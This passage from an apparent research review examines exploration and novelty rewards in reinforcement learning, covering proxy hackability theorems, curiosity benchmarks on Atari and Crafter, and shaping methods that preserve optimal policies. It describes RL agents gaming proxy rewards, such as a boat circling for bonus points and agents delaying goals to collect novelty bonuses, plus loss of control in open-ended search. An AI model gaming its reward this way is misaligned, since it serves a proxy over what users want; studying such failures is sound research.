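Skalse and colleagues prove that such conflicts are nearly universal. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly that the policies can vary a little in every direction. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless the two sets of weights point the same way, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered, because those policies also contain an open set.

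The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas a count bonus depends on history. The theorem can still apply at a single moment if the bonuses are frozen at their current values. A designer could also include the visit counts in the state, capping them to keep the number of states finite.

Skalse and colleagues show that a useful, unhackable proxy exists when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction: the result fails if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result from rewards to models of how the world works. If two models rank policies differently, an improvement under one can be a mistake under the other when the set of policies is large enough. A teacher that invents practice environments faces the same danger, even if it copies the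 user's reward perfectly.

The theorem concerns only whether a bad pair of policies exists. Training may never encounter that pair, so hacking may not happen. The definition also includes harmless cases, such as a policy that would serve the user very well but scores badly on the proxy. Direct objectives are hackable under it too, just as novelty is. In the maze, a robot that always stops in a dead end 10 metres from the exit scores better on closeness than one that reaches the exit one time in ten and otherwise stops 100 metres away, but only the second is useful. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer closeness to novelty. That choice depends on how often and how badly each proxy fails.

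Other researchers have used less strict tests. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), start with a proxy that correlates with the user's reward under some reference policy. They call it hackable only if the best policy for the proxy serves the user worse than the reference policy does. By that test, a courier that explores too much is acceptable if it delivers more parcels than the user's previous courier.

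*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models strong optimisation as keeping only the cases where the proxy exceeds an ever higher threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that this selection stays useful if extreme values are more common in the user's goal than in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the error, selection becomes useless and eventually harmful. When the proxy is novelty, the outcome would depend on whether an agent's strangest behaviours more often advance the user's goal or are merely strange.

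### What a novelty score leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something the user values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that improves the attributes of the world included in its objective, while limited resources force trade-offs with the attributes it omits. They prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the robot can raise its score by reducing any that are still above it.

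Suppose a household robot has ten hours a week to divide between exploring the house and doing chores. The user benefits from both, since a robot that knows the house is more useful, but each extra hour of either is worth less than the last. The value to the user is √(exploring hours) + √(chore hours), but the robot's score depends only on exploring.

| Hours exploring | Hours on chores | Value to the user |
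|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Following the novelty score helps the user at first, but the gains later disappear and the user ends up worse off than at the start. A short trial would have made the score look good.

The loss in this example has a limit because chores can't take less than zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or bad for the user, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. Their model is abstract and assumes that the robot eventually maximizes its proxy, which real training often doesn't achieve.

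### When there is no fixed task

Lehman and Stanley could count failures in the maze because they knew where the exit was. There is no equivalent count for an agent with no fixed task. Skalse and colleagues describe systems in which the true reward rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Plotting both rewards would reveal the collapse, but a purely curious agent provides only the proxy, which is also hard to interpret. A falling novelty bonus might mean that the agent has explored the whole house or that it is stuck in a corner, and a steady bonus might come from useful discoveries or from the empty space outside a maze.

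Early choices also affect what the agent can discover later. Novelty search generates new candidates by altering the most novel ones so far. A robot that starts with the pantry will tend to produce variations on pouring and stacking, while one that starts with the toolbox will produce different behaviors. Both may score high on novelty, even though only one is learning anything the user needs.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, analyse this loss of control by separating what the experimenter hopes for, what the software rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward nearly always translates the experimenter's hope directly. In open-ended search, it is often a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good, like a funding agency's rules for supporting research. The designer influences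 what the search produces only indirectly, and small changes at the start may have large effects that are hard to predict.

They see a tension between creativity and control, and as a metaphor they compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including better ways to build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share, which probably slows discovery. The real cases they cite are mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can redirect the products of an open-ended process. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great damage without solving the problem they were brought in for.

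Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that drift can be valuable. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet people came to care about justice, art and love, and most of us are glad of it. This suggests that tight control can prevent good outcomes, but it should reassure users less, because people judge the results of evolution by values that evolution itself produced. A user judges an agent by values the user already had, so a warehouse owner whose robots developed interests of their own would probably not see that as progress.

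To measure how much early accidents matter, they propose running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies end up very different, the designer has little control over the outcome. They also suggest a benchmark in which a search has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. They did not run these experiments, and they say that much of the existing evidence doesn't support firm conclusions.

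### Is a moving objective harder to over-optimise?

A defender of novelty rewards could reply that over-optimisation needs a fixed target. The reply is right about loops like the one Skalse and colleagues mention, in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect bonus points and never followed the track. A count bonus would shrink with every lap, so the boat would eventually do better by going somewhere else.

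It is wrong about over-optimisation in general. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, each needing ten episodes out of a budget of 500, the learner could receive a count bonus of 1/√N for its N-th attempt at a task.

| How the learner spends 500 episodes | Total bonus | Tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| All on one task | 43 | 1 |
| Ten on each of 50 tasks | 251 | 50 |
| Five on each of 100 tasks | 323 | 0 |

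A learner that always picks its least-practised task ends up in the last row, with the highest possible bonus and no skills. The learner in the middle row seeks novelty less and serves the user better. The bonus for each task changes with every attempt, but the total over the run is a fixed function of how many times the learner tries each task. A learner can over-optimise that total like any other proxy.

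Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the objective can help if a person does it for the right reasons. In the household example, an extra hour of exploring is worth about 0.5 to the user at the start, compared with 0.17 for an extra hour of chores, so it makes sense to score the robot on exploring. At five hours each, an extra hour of either is worth 0.22, and a person watching the results should stop the robot there. A novelty bonus falls as the robot gets to know the house. That might happen after two hours a week, or never if the family keeps moving things around, so the bonus would fall at the right moment only by luck.

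The guarantee of steady improvement requires the person to keep choosing the attributes that currently matter most. It also requires the robot to avoid wasting resources and to change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot can waste resources freely, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The user has no such role when an agent recalculates its own bonus after every step, because the bonus changes whether or not anyone has looked at the results.

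## How closely do exploration rewards track success at the user's tasks?

Researchers have mostly used video games to measure how far exploration rewards diverge from the user's goals, because the score can stand for what a user wants. They can hide the score from the agent during training and check it afterwards.

### Playing for surprise alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They withheld the signal that a game has ended because it carries information about the score. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can score well if it gets a reward of one point for every step it stays alive.

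Their agents predicted a compressed description of the screen, since predicting raw images worked badly in every environment. Agents whose description kept the features that help identify their own actions scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents whose description came from a neural network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once found 11 levels without ever receiving a point.

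Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than random play. Still, most scores rose during training, and some came close to those of agents trained on the score.

In Breakout, an agent can score points as a by-product of seeking curiosity reward. Each brick it hits disappears and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict and so earns more reward. The agent also avoids dying, because losing its last life returns the wall to its familiar starting state, which earns little curiosity reward.

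Burda and colleagues suspect that games make curiosity look more effective than it is, since game designers are "very good at setting up curriculums". Novelty and score rise together in games because designers who want people to keep playing put new scenery behind each success, whereas warehouses and hospital wards aren't designed this way.

Two of their other environments support this suspicion. In one, a simulated four-legged "ant" is scored on how far it travels along a racetrack. Curiosity produced something like walking, but the ant could go in any direction, so the score was a poor measure of what it had learned. In the other, two curious players faced each other at Pong. Their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down and began to cycle through background colours. The players had learned impressive control of the ball, but this would have been of little use to someone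 who wanted a player that wins points.

A cleaner test would keep the game the same and change what counts as success. Suppose one user wants Mario to reach the last level and another wants him to collect every coin in the first level. A purely curious agent would behave identically for both, and probably only the first user would find curiosity useful. Burda and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results can't show how much of the agent's success came from curiosity and how much from the design of the levels.

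Researchers tested the noisy screen, which until then had mostly been a thought experiment, by putting a television in a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel at random. In this experiment, the agents also earned a reward for reaching a goal room. They learned much more slowly with the television there, although some eventually reached the goal reliably.

### Beyond Montezuma's Revenge

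Much of the early enthusiasm for exploration bonuses came from one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and scores only for things like finding a key or opening a door. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) added a bonus based on pseudo-counts to the score of five hard games and reported quick progress on several, especially Montezuma's Revenge and Venture.

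Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, checked whether such gains appear in other games. Earlier comparisons had mixed learning algorithms and training lengths, so Taïga and colleagues trained agents with each bonus using the same algorithm for 200 million frames of play. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Their baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best and occasionally a random one. By the end of the schedule, only 1% of its actions were random.

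On Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline did poorly, while the bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. One of the 2016 pseudo-count methods reached 5,000, matching the newer bonuses. But on five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than the baseline, and on Gravitar the baseline was clearly ahead. On easier games, pseudo-counts lowered the score on all but Seaquest, and the two curiosity bonuses only matched the baseline. *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), a fuller version of the study, suggests that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may come more from changes in the agents' architecture than from better exploration.

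The bonuses might have done better with separate tuning for each game, and Taïga and colleagues left out some techniques that had been important to one bonus's published success. However, a user's future tasks are more like the games that nobody tuned for, because a designer can't tune a bonus on tasks the user hasn't asked for yet.

### What a correlation of 0.54 means

Training a new agent for every exploration reward is slow. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared rewards more quickly by recording the whole training of a varied set of agents and then calculating how much of each exploration measure every agent had achieved.

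Seven agents played three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) for 100 million frames each. One did nothing, one acted at random and one trained on the game score. The other four each trained on one of two curiosity rewards, either alone or together with the score. Five of the seven also played a version of Minecraft that rewards chopping wood, for 12 million frames each. This gave 26 agent-game pairs and about 2.1 billion steps in total.

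For each pair, Matusch and colleagues calculated three exploration measures. Input entropy is high when an agent sees many different images about equally often. Information gain measures how much the record reveals about which image follows which action. Their version of empowerment measures how much influence the agent actually used, whereas the formula given earlier measures the most it could have had. They then correlated each measure with the game score and with similarity to human play.

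| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity to human play | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise together in a perfect straight line. With a correlation of 0.54, a straight-line fit on input entropy would explain about 29% of the variation in score (0.54 squared is 0.29). Exploration and success are related in this data, but the fit leaves most of the variation in success unexplained.

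Even this may be an overestimate, because one of the seven agents does nothing. It sees almost nothing and scores zero in every game, which by itself creates a correlation. An exploration measure isn't needed to distinguish an agent that plays from one that doesn't. Matusch and colleagues published the individual results, so the figures for input entropy can be recalculated without the inactive agent.

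| Game | Correlation of input entropy with score, all agents | Without the agent that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | Unclear |

In Minecraft, the scores of the four remaining agents range from 0.0011 to 0.0013, and rounding hides any pattern. With so few agents, none of the figures for single games, including the negative ones, is statistically reliable. But the relation remains strong only in Breakout, the game in which Burda and colleagues could explain why curiosity earns points.

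The individual agents show the same pattern. In both Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the highest input entropy had trained on curiosity alone. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and fights off sharks, that agent scored slightly less than the random agent and about a twelfth as much as the best one. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored about a twentieth as much as the best agent, which had trained on the same curiosity reward together with the game score.

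The measures are rough. To make the calculation feasible, Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels. Turning the camera in Minecraft changes most of those pixels, which is probably why the random agent had the highest input entropy there.

The result for information gain also depends on how the researchers counted transitions from one image to another. Their main version counts each transition once, however often the agent sees it. They argue that this suits nearly deterministic games, where one observation shows that a transition is possible. When they used raw counts, as in the textbook version, the correlation with score changed from 0.49 to −0.44, so a designer who chose that version would have concluded the opposite. Two other formulas gave 0.55 and 0.52, so the positive result doesn't depend on a single formula.

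Matusch and colleagues stress the higher correlations with human play, and recommend exploration rewards for designers who want agents that behave like people. They measure similarity as the number of distinct images that both the agent and the human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. An agent that stays in one corner can't score well, so the measure partly rewards coverage, which input entropy also measures. When similarity was based instead on how often each image appears, its correlation with input entropy fell from 0.89 to 0.77, which is still high. But resembling a human player helps a user only if the players were trying to do what the user wants, and Matusch and colleagues didn't know what instructions the players had received.

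A deeper problem with using any such correlation to choose a training reward is that training pushes the rewarded quantity far beyond the range in which the correlation was measured. Among the household robots described earlier, a survey of those that explore for between one and five hours would find that more exploring goes with more value to the user. If a designer then rewarded exploring, training would produce the robot that does no chores.

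### Children, adults and agents in the same game

A more recent study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), compared people with agents trained directly on exploration rewards. In it, 26 children and 24 adults played Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without being told what to aim for. They couldn't see the game's tree of achievements, such as collecting wood and then building a table with it.

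Three kinds of agent learned the same game over a million steps. The first earned rewards at the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations. The second earned them for spreading its experience over varied states. The third earned a point the first time it reached each achievement in an episode, plus small amounts for changes in health.

The agent with the achievement reward beat the two curiosity-driven agents on most of the scores, and its average achievements per episode were comparable to the adults'. This is partly because most of the scores count achievements. But Crafter's achievements cover every meaningful change a player can make, so earning them is about as close to "do something new" as a task can be. If curiosity rewards fall short even on this task, they will probably fall further short on a narrow one.

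The curious agents did not even explore more than the achievement agent by the researchers' measures. The agent trained on novelty at the boundary matched the achievement agent on entropy and empowerment. The one trained for varied states came last of the three on every measure, including entropy. It may have failed to learn its reward well. Its reward also measured variety in the agent's own internal representation, while Lidayan and colleagues measured it by what the player faces, carries and gains, so an agent could score well on one measure and poorly on the other.

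Among the human players, entropy and empowerment correlated with more achievements, but information gain did not, although it had ranked second of the three in the earlier results. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. They also found that entropy rises fast and then levels off while empowerment keeps rising, so they propose rewarding entropy early in learning and empowerment later.

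The sample was small. Most of the players had played Minecraft before, whereas the agents started from scratch and needed over a hundred times as much play to reach similar scores. The results may not carry over to systems that, like people, begin with broad knowledge.

### Practising first and hearing the task later

Baldassarre and colleagues' two-phase design measures how well a robot performs the user's tasks after a period of free practice. A score during the practice itself may be the wrong measure, because an agent that ignored it while exploring might still have learned a lot that helps it later.

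The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) follows this plan. An agent first spends up to 2 million steps in a simulated body with only an exploration reward, then gets 100,000 steps to learn a task with a task reward. There are three bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged one has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm has to reach four different targets. A score of 100% means the agent performs as well as one trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

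None of the eight exploration methods tested came near that on most tasks, and the best reached between 40% and 70%. When agents received exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, those that started from random weights did about as well as those that started from most kinds of free practice.

Laskin and colleagues also tested whether more practice helped, by comparing agents after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. They grouped the methods into three families and tested each family in three bodies, with and without camera images, for a total of 18 comparisons. In 9 of the 18, longer practice either failed to improve task performance or made it worse. They call this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods. A user therefore can't assume that a self-directed agent will become more useful if left alone for longer.

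The benchmark does not count the steps agents spend on free practice, so it measures what Narvekar and colleagues call weak transfer. When those steps are counted, free practice is much easier to justify if several tasks share it. For one task, practice and fine-tuning together take 2.1 million steps, while 2 million steps of direct training would give 100%. For all four tasks in one body, the shared practice and four rounds of fine-tuning take 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for training on each task separately.

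Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) got far better results on the same benchmark with camera images in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*. Their agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and train partly on experience simulated with it. Longer practice improved these agents' overall results for every family of exploration reward. The best method reached 94%, compared with 28% for the same kind of agent with no practice. When the researchers extended practice to 5 million steps, the results kept rising or held steady, apart from two slight drops near the end.

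To find out why practice helped these agents so much more, Rajeswar and colleagues tested which parts of an agent were worth keeping once it was given a task. Besides the world model, an agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow.

| Part of the agent | What it learns in free practice | Effect of keeping it for the task |
|---|---|---|
| World model | What each action leads to | The largest gain overall |
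| Actor | Which actions lead to surprise | Helps both walkers, harms the arm |
| Critic | How much surprise to expect | Worse throughout |

A world model remains accurate when the reward changes because the laws of motion stay the same. The critic, however, has learned to predict future exploration reward, which no longer matters. Keeping the actor helps with some tasks and hurts with others. An actor that has learned to move a body energetically has learned part of how to run, but one that has learned to swing an arm far from its starting position tends to miss a nearby target. When Rajeswar and colleagues shrank the area around the target that earned a reward, keeping the actor did more harm.

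Laskin and colleagues' agents had no world model, and the exploration reward had shaped every part they carried over, which would explain why extra practice so often failed to help them. An important caveat to the better results is that the simulated bodies and their surroundings hardly change between practice and task. When Rajeswar and colleagues added delays, noise and altered leg lengths after practice, practice still beat a fresh start with the same 100,000 steps, but they call for benchmarks with larger changes.

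They also checked whether an exploration reward is related to later success on particular tasks. For each task, they calculated how much curiosity reward the practised agents would get for watching an expert's solution, and compared this with how well the agents later did. The correlations for four rewards ranged from −0.60 to −0.03, and only the −0.60 correlation was statistically significant. The negative sign makes sense, since an agent that still finds the expert's solution surprising hasn't yet learned the part of the world that the task needs. A user with a few recorded solutions could use this as a simple check on whether practice has covered what the tasks require, although twelve tasks are weak evidence that the check works.

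### The price of being ready for every task

Jin, Krishnamurthy, Simchowitz and Yu (2020) proved in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can explore in a way that is guaranteed to prepare it for whatever the user asks, provided the environment has a limited number of distinct states.

In their procedure, the agent learns a policy for reaching each state as often as possible, rather than relying on surprise. It then explores with a mixture of these policies and records what follows each action to estimate the probabilities of moving from one state to another. When the user supplies a reward function, the agent uses these estimates to plan without further practice. The agent gives little attention to states that are almost impossible to reach, but this does no harm because no policy could earn much reward there.

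With high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible return by at most ε, for every reward function at once. The number of practice episodes this takes grows in proportion to

S²A/ε²

where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions, multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of an episode. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the S²A/ε² part in the worst case. Halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as many episodes, and ten times as many states take a hundred times as many.

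If the agent knows the reward from the start, the corresponding figure is about SA/ε². Not knowing the task adds a factor of S because a future user could care about any state that might follow an action, so the agent has to estimate the probability of each one. When the agent knows the task, it only has to estimate one number, which is how good the action's results are on average.

In a world with 1,000 states, preparing an agent for every possible task therefore takes roughly 1,000 times as much practice as teaching it one known task. A user with five tasks could train the agent on each separately with about five times the practice needed for one. In the worst case, preparing for every task is worthwhile only when the user has about as many tasks as the environment has states, or can't say in advance what the tasks will be.

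The procedure needs far more exploration in real environments, which have many more states. Even the tiny images that Matusch and colleagues used, with 64 pixels and four levels of brightness, allow 4⁶⁴ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Most of these never occur, and agents that learn from images can reduce the exploration needed by treating similar scenes alike, but the proof for distinct states then no longer covers them. The procedure also trains the agent to reach states that the user wants it to avoid. A household robot that followed it would learn to break glasses as reliably as it could, in case somebody later asked it to.

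## What happens when an exploration reward is added to the task reward?

The agents in those experiments practised first and learned the task afterwards. A designer who knows the task from the start can instead train the agent on both rewards at once:

total reward = task reward + w × exploration bonus

The weight w sets how much the exploration bonus counts relative to the task reward. The bonus helps the agent get started, but it can also change which policy earns the most combined reward.

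### Twenty steps and an exit

Suppose an episode lasts at most 20 steps. The agent can reach an exit at step 5, which pays 10 and ends the episode. Each step into a new room pays a bonus of w. There are enough new rooms to fill the whole episode, but an agent that goes into them can't get back to the exit in time. It can do one of two things:

- Leaving earns 10 + 5w.
- Wandering earns 20w.

Wandering earns more total reward than leaving when 15w is more than 10, or w is above 2/3. With w = 1, wandering earns 20 and leaving earns 15. The user cares only about the exit, so they get nothing if the agent wanders and 10 if it leaves. More training won't help, because wandering is the best policy for the combined reward.

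Reducing w below 2/3 solves the problem only because the new rooms are a dead end. If they led back to the exit, the agent could wander first and leave at step 20, earning 10 + 20w. For any w above zero, this is more than it would earn by leaving at step 5, but the user has to wait 15 steps longer.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, call this "procrastinating". They measured it in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square that pays 1. Their bonus was w/n for the nth visit to a square in the same episode. Suppose the agent is next to the goal and has spent n steps on its current square. By their formula, waiting one more step pays if

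1 − γ < w/(n + 1)

where γ is the discount factor. The left side is the cost of reaching the goal one step later, and the right side is the extra bonus. With γ = 0.995 and w = 0.02, the cost is 0.005 and the first wait earns 0.01, so the agent does better by waiting. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.005, the cost is 0.01 and a wait earns at most 0.0025, so waiting never pays.

The trained agents behaved as the formula predicts. In the second setting, agents took an average of 37 steps to reach the goal with the bonus and 36 without it. In the first setting, agents without the bonus almost never reached the goal within the 640 steps allowed. Agents with the bonus learned to reach it, but the bonus then slowed them down, and they took about 60 steps.

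### Bonuses that run out and bonuses that start again

A bonus can depend on visits over the agent's whole lifetime or only within the current episode. If the bonus for a room in the 20-step example is 1/√N on the Nth lifetime visit, and the agent has visited all the rooms equally often, the bonus falls from 1 to 0.71 on the second visit and 0.58 on the third. Because 0.58 is below 2/3, leaving then becomes the best policy. If the count restarts every episode, as it did in DoorKey, the bonus returns to 1 each time and wandering remains the best policy.

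Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can keep pulling policies away from the best one, so they favour rewards that fade, such as information gain. But Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that even after a bonus fades, an agent's estimate of a place's value still includes the bonus it once received there. Agents therefore explore too much and may get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

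A designer can also lower the exploration reward's weight on a schedule. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that this worked better than a constant weight across Atari games. Their exploration reward was random network distillation, which trains one neural network to match the outputs of another with fixed random parameters and uses the error as the agent's reward. The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar.

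The same approach worked poorly in Montezuma's Revenge. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) steadily reduced the weight on the exploration bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the halfway point approached and never recovered. To set such a schedule, a designer has to guess when the agent will no longer need the bonus, and in a hard game that may be later than the designer expects.

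No single constant weight on the exploration reward works well in every game. When Chen and colleagues tuned the weight separately for several games, a weight that made the exploration and task rewards about equal in size helped a lot in James Bond but hurt performance in Yars' Revenge.

### Making the task reward a condition

Caron and colleagues note that adding a bonus can be viewed as maximising the task reward on condition that the agent explores at least a certain amount. The user never set that condition. Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), reverses the roles:

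maximise J(task + bonus), subject to J(task) = the highest possible J(task)

J is again the expected return. In the 20-step example, only policies that earn the full 10 are allowed, so the agent has to leave. The bonus can still determine which of two routes to the exit the agent takes when both are equally good for the user.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance. EIPO replaces it with the return of a second policy, which trains on the task reward alone. The two policies learn in turns:

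1. The mixed policy, which also gets the bonus, acts in the environment. The task policy learns from what happens, so it can benefit from discoveries it would not have made itself.
2. When this stops bringing improvement, the task policy acts and the mixed policy learns, with the task reward multiplied by 1 + α.
3. The algorithm then compares their task returns. If the mixed policy earns less than the task policy, α rises and the task reward counts for more. If it earns more, α falls.

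With w = 1 in the example, leaving yields 10(1 + α) + 5 and wandering yields 20, so leaving is the best choice when α is above 0.5. Learning from another policy's experience works only if the two policies behave similarly, so EIPO also limits how far apart each update can move them.

Chen and colleagues first tried this on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places every episode. Agents with an ordinary exploration bonus went toward the dots and did worse than agents with no bonus. Agents trained with EIPO did best. EIPO's α fell for the first half a million steps, while the agent was searching for the goal, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found it.

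They then ran 61 Atari games with at least five runs per method. To compare two methods, they estimated the probability that one would outscore the other across the games. The ordinary bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring the task reward alone, which is about chance. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of doing so (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). In the games where the ordinary bonus helps, EIPO's average score was slightly higher than the bonus's, but the intervals overlap widely. EIPO therefore seems to avoid most of the bonus's harm while keeping its benefit.

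With a probability of 0.65, EIPO still doesn't win about one comparison in three, and its gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus. The condition is also weak when the second policy is poor. If neither policy has ever found the exit, both have a task return of zero, so the condition holds however much the agent wanders. That is reasonable early in training, but the method can't guarantee that the wandering will end.

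### Bonuses that cancel out

Another remedy does come with a guarantee. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that designers can add certain rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. It works because the added rewards cancel when summed over an episode. With no discounting (γ = 1), the agent receives Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, which add up to the last potential minus the first. In the same way, a hiker's total climb minus total descent depends only on where the walk starts and ends. Forbes and colleagues (2024) recount the case of a simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving towards a goal, that rode in small circles and collected the reward on every lap. With a potential, the cyclist would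 have lost as much reward on the second half of each circle as it gained on the first.

If a task has episodes that end, the designer must also set the potential to zero at the end of each one, wherever the agent is. Otherwise an agent could gain by ending its episode in a state with a high potential. In the 20-step example, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the exit, so it starts at −5. An agent that leaves gains 1 on each of its five steps, for a total of 5. An agent that wanders until it is 12 steps away loses 7, then gains 12 when the potential is set to zero, which also totals 5. Reaching the exit is worth another 10, so the totals are 15 for leaving and 5 for wandering, and the difference is still 10.

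In *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the theorem states that a policy is best with the shaping reward if and only if it is best without it. The paper also warns that novelty bonuses may not have the form the theorem requires, because they depend on the agent's history and no fixed table of potentials reproduces them.

Forbes and colleagues (2024) add the bonus as usual, then subtract the sum of all the bonuses at the last step. The total reward is then 10 + 5w − 5w = 10 for leaving and 20w − 20w = 0 for wandering. They prove that this preserves the best policies as long as the bonus for a step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition, but empowerment doesn't. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay.

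A bonus that adds up to zero can still help because the agent learns slowly. For a while, it responds to the positive rewards but has not yet learned about the deductions that cancel them, and during that time it explores. The benefit therefore comes before the guarantee applies, since the guarantee is for an agent that has finished learning.

In the DoorKey setting where the plain bonus led to 60-step episodes, taking the bonus back at the end of each episode reduced the average to 52 steps. Taking it back after ten steps reduced the average to 37, and after one step to 36. All three versions first subtracted the average bonus from each individual bonus. Without that adjustment, agents that lost the bonus at the end never learned to reach the goal reliably, perhaps because the large final deduction made the last part of every episode look bad.

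### A guarantee that costs too much

The 2024 methods failed in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents whose bonuses were all deducted at the end of the episode never scored a point. The deduction has to make up for discounting, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a final deduction of about 23,000. Deducting each bonus one step after it is given avoids this growth, but agents trained that way still scored significantly less than agents with the plain bonus and no guarantee.

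Forbes and colleagues responded in 2025 with a correction that leaves the bonus alone unless it would change which action is best. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action is worse for the task, the algorithm cuts its bonus until the action is also worse in total. If an action is as good as any other for the task, the algorithm ensures that the bonus doesn't make it worse in total. With w = 1 in the 20-step example, wandering has the higher total, 20 to 15, so the algorithm cuts its bonus by slightly more than 5 and the agent keeps the rest of its bonuses.

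The estimates are poor at the start of training, so the best version phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, it scored higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038), and all versions beat the earlier methods that preserve the best policy. These results come from one game, and their statistical significance is modest. The proof also assumes accurate estimates, and an agent that has never found the exit can't accurately estimate what it loses by wandering. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this method among several that go beyond potential-based shaping, including one that defines shaping over what the agent knows as well as where it is.

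*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that preserving the best policy is the right aim. Real agents have limited memory, data and computing power and often never reach the best policy, so a reward that changes the best policy may still lead them to a better one than they would otherwise find. The paper's algorithm learns such a reward. The policy trains on the sum of the task and intrinsic rewards, while the intrinsic reward changes only in ways that should increase the task reward. The algorithm improved results in most but not all of the 15 Atari games tested. The plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge supports the paper's argument, since it did better than several methods proven to preserve the best policy.

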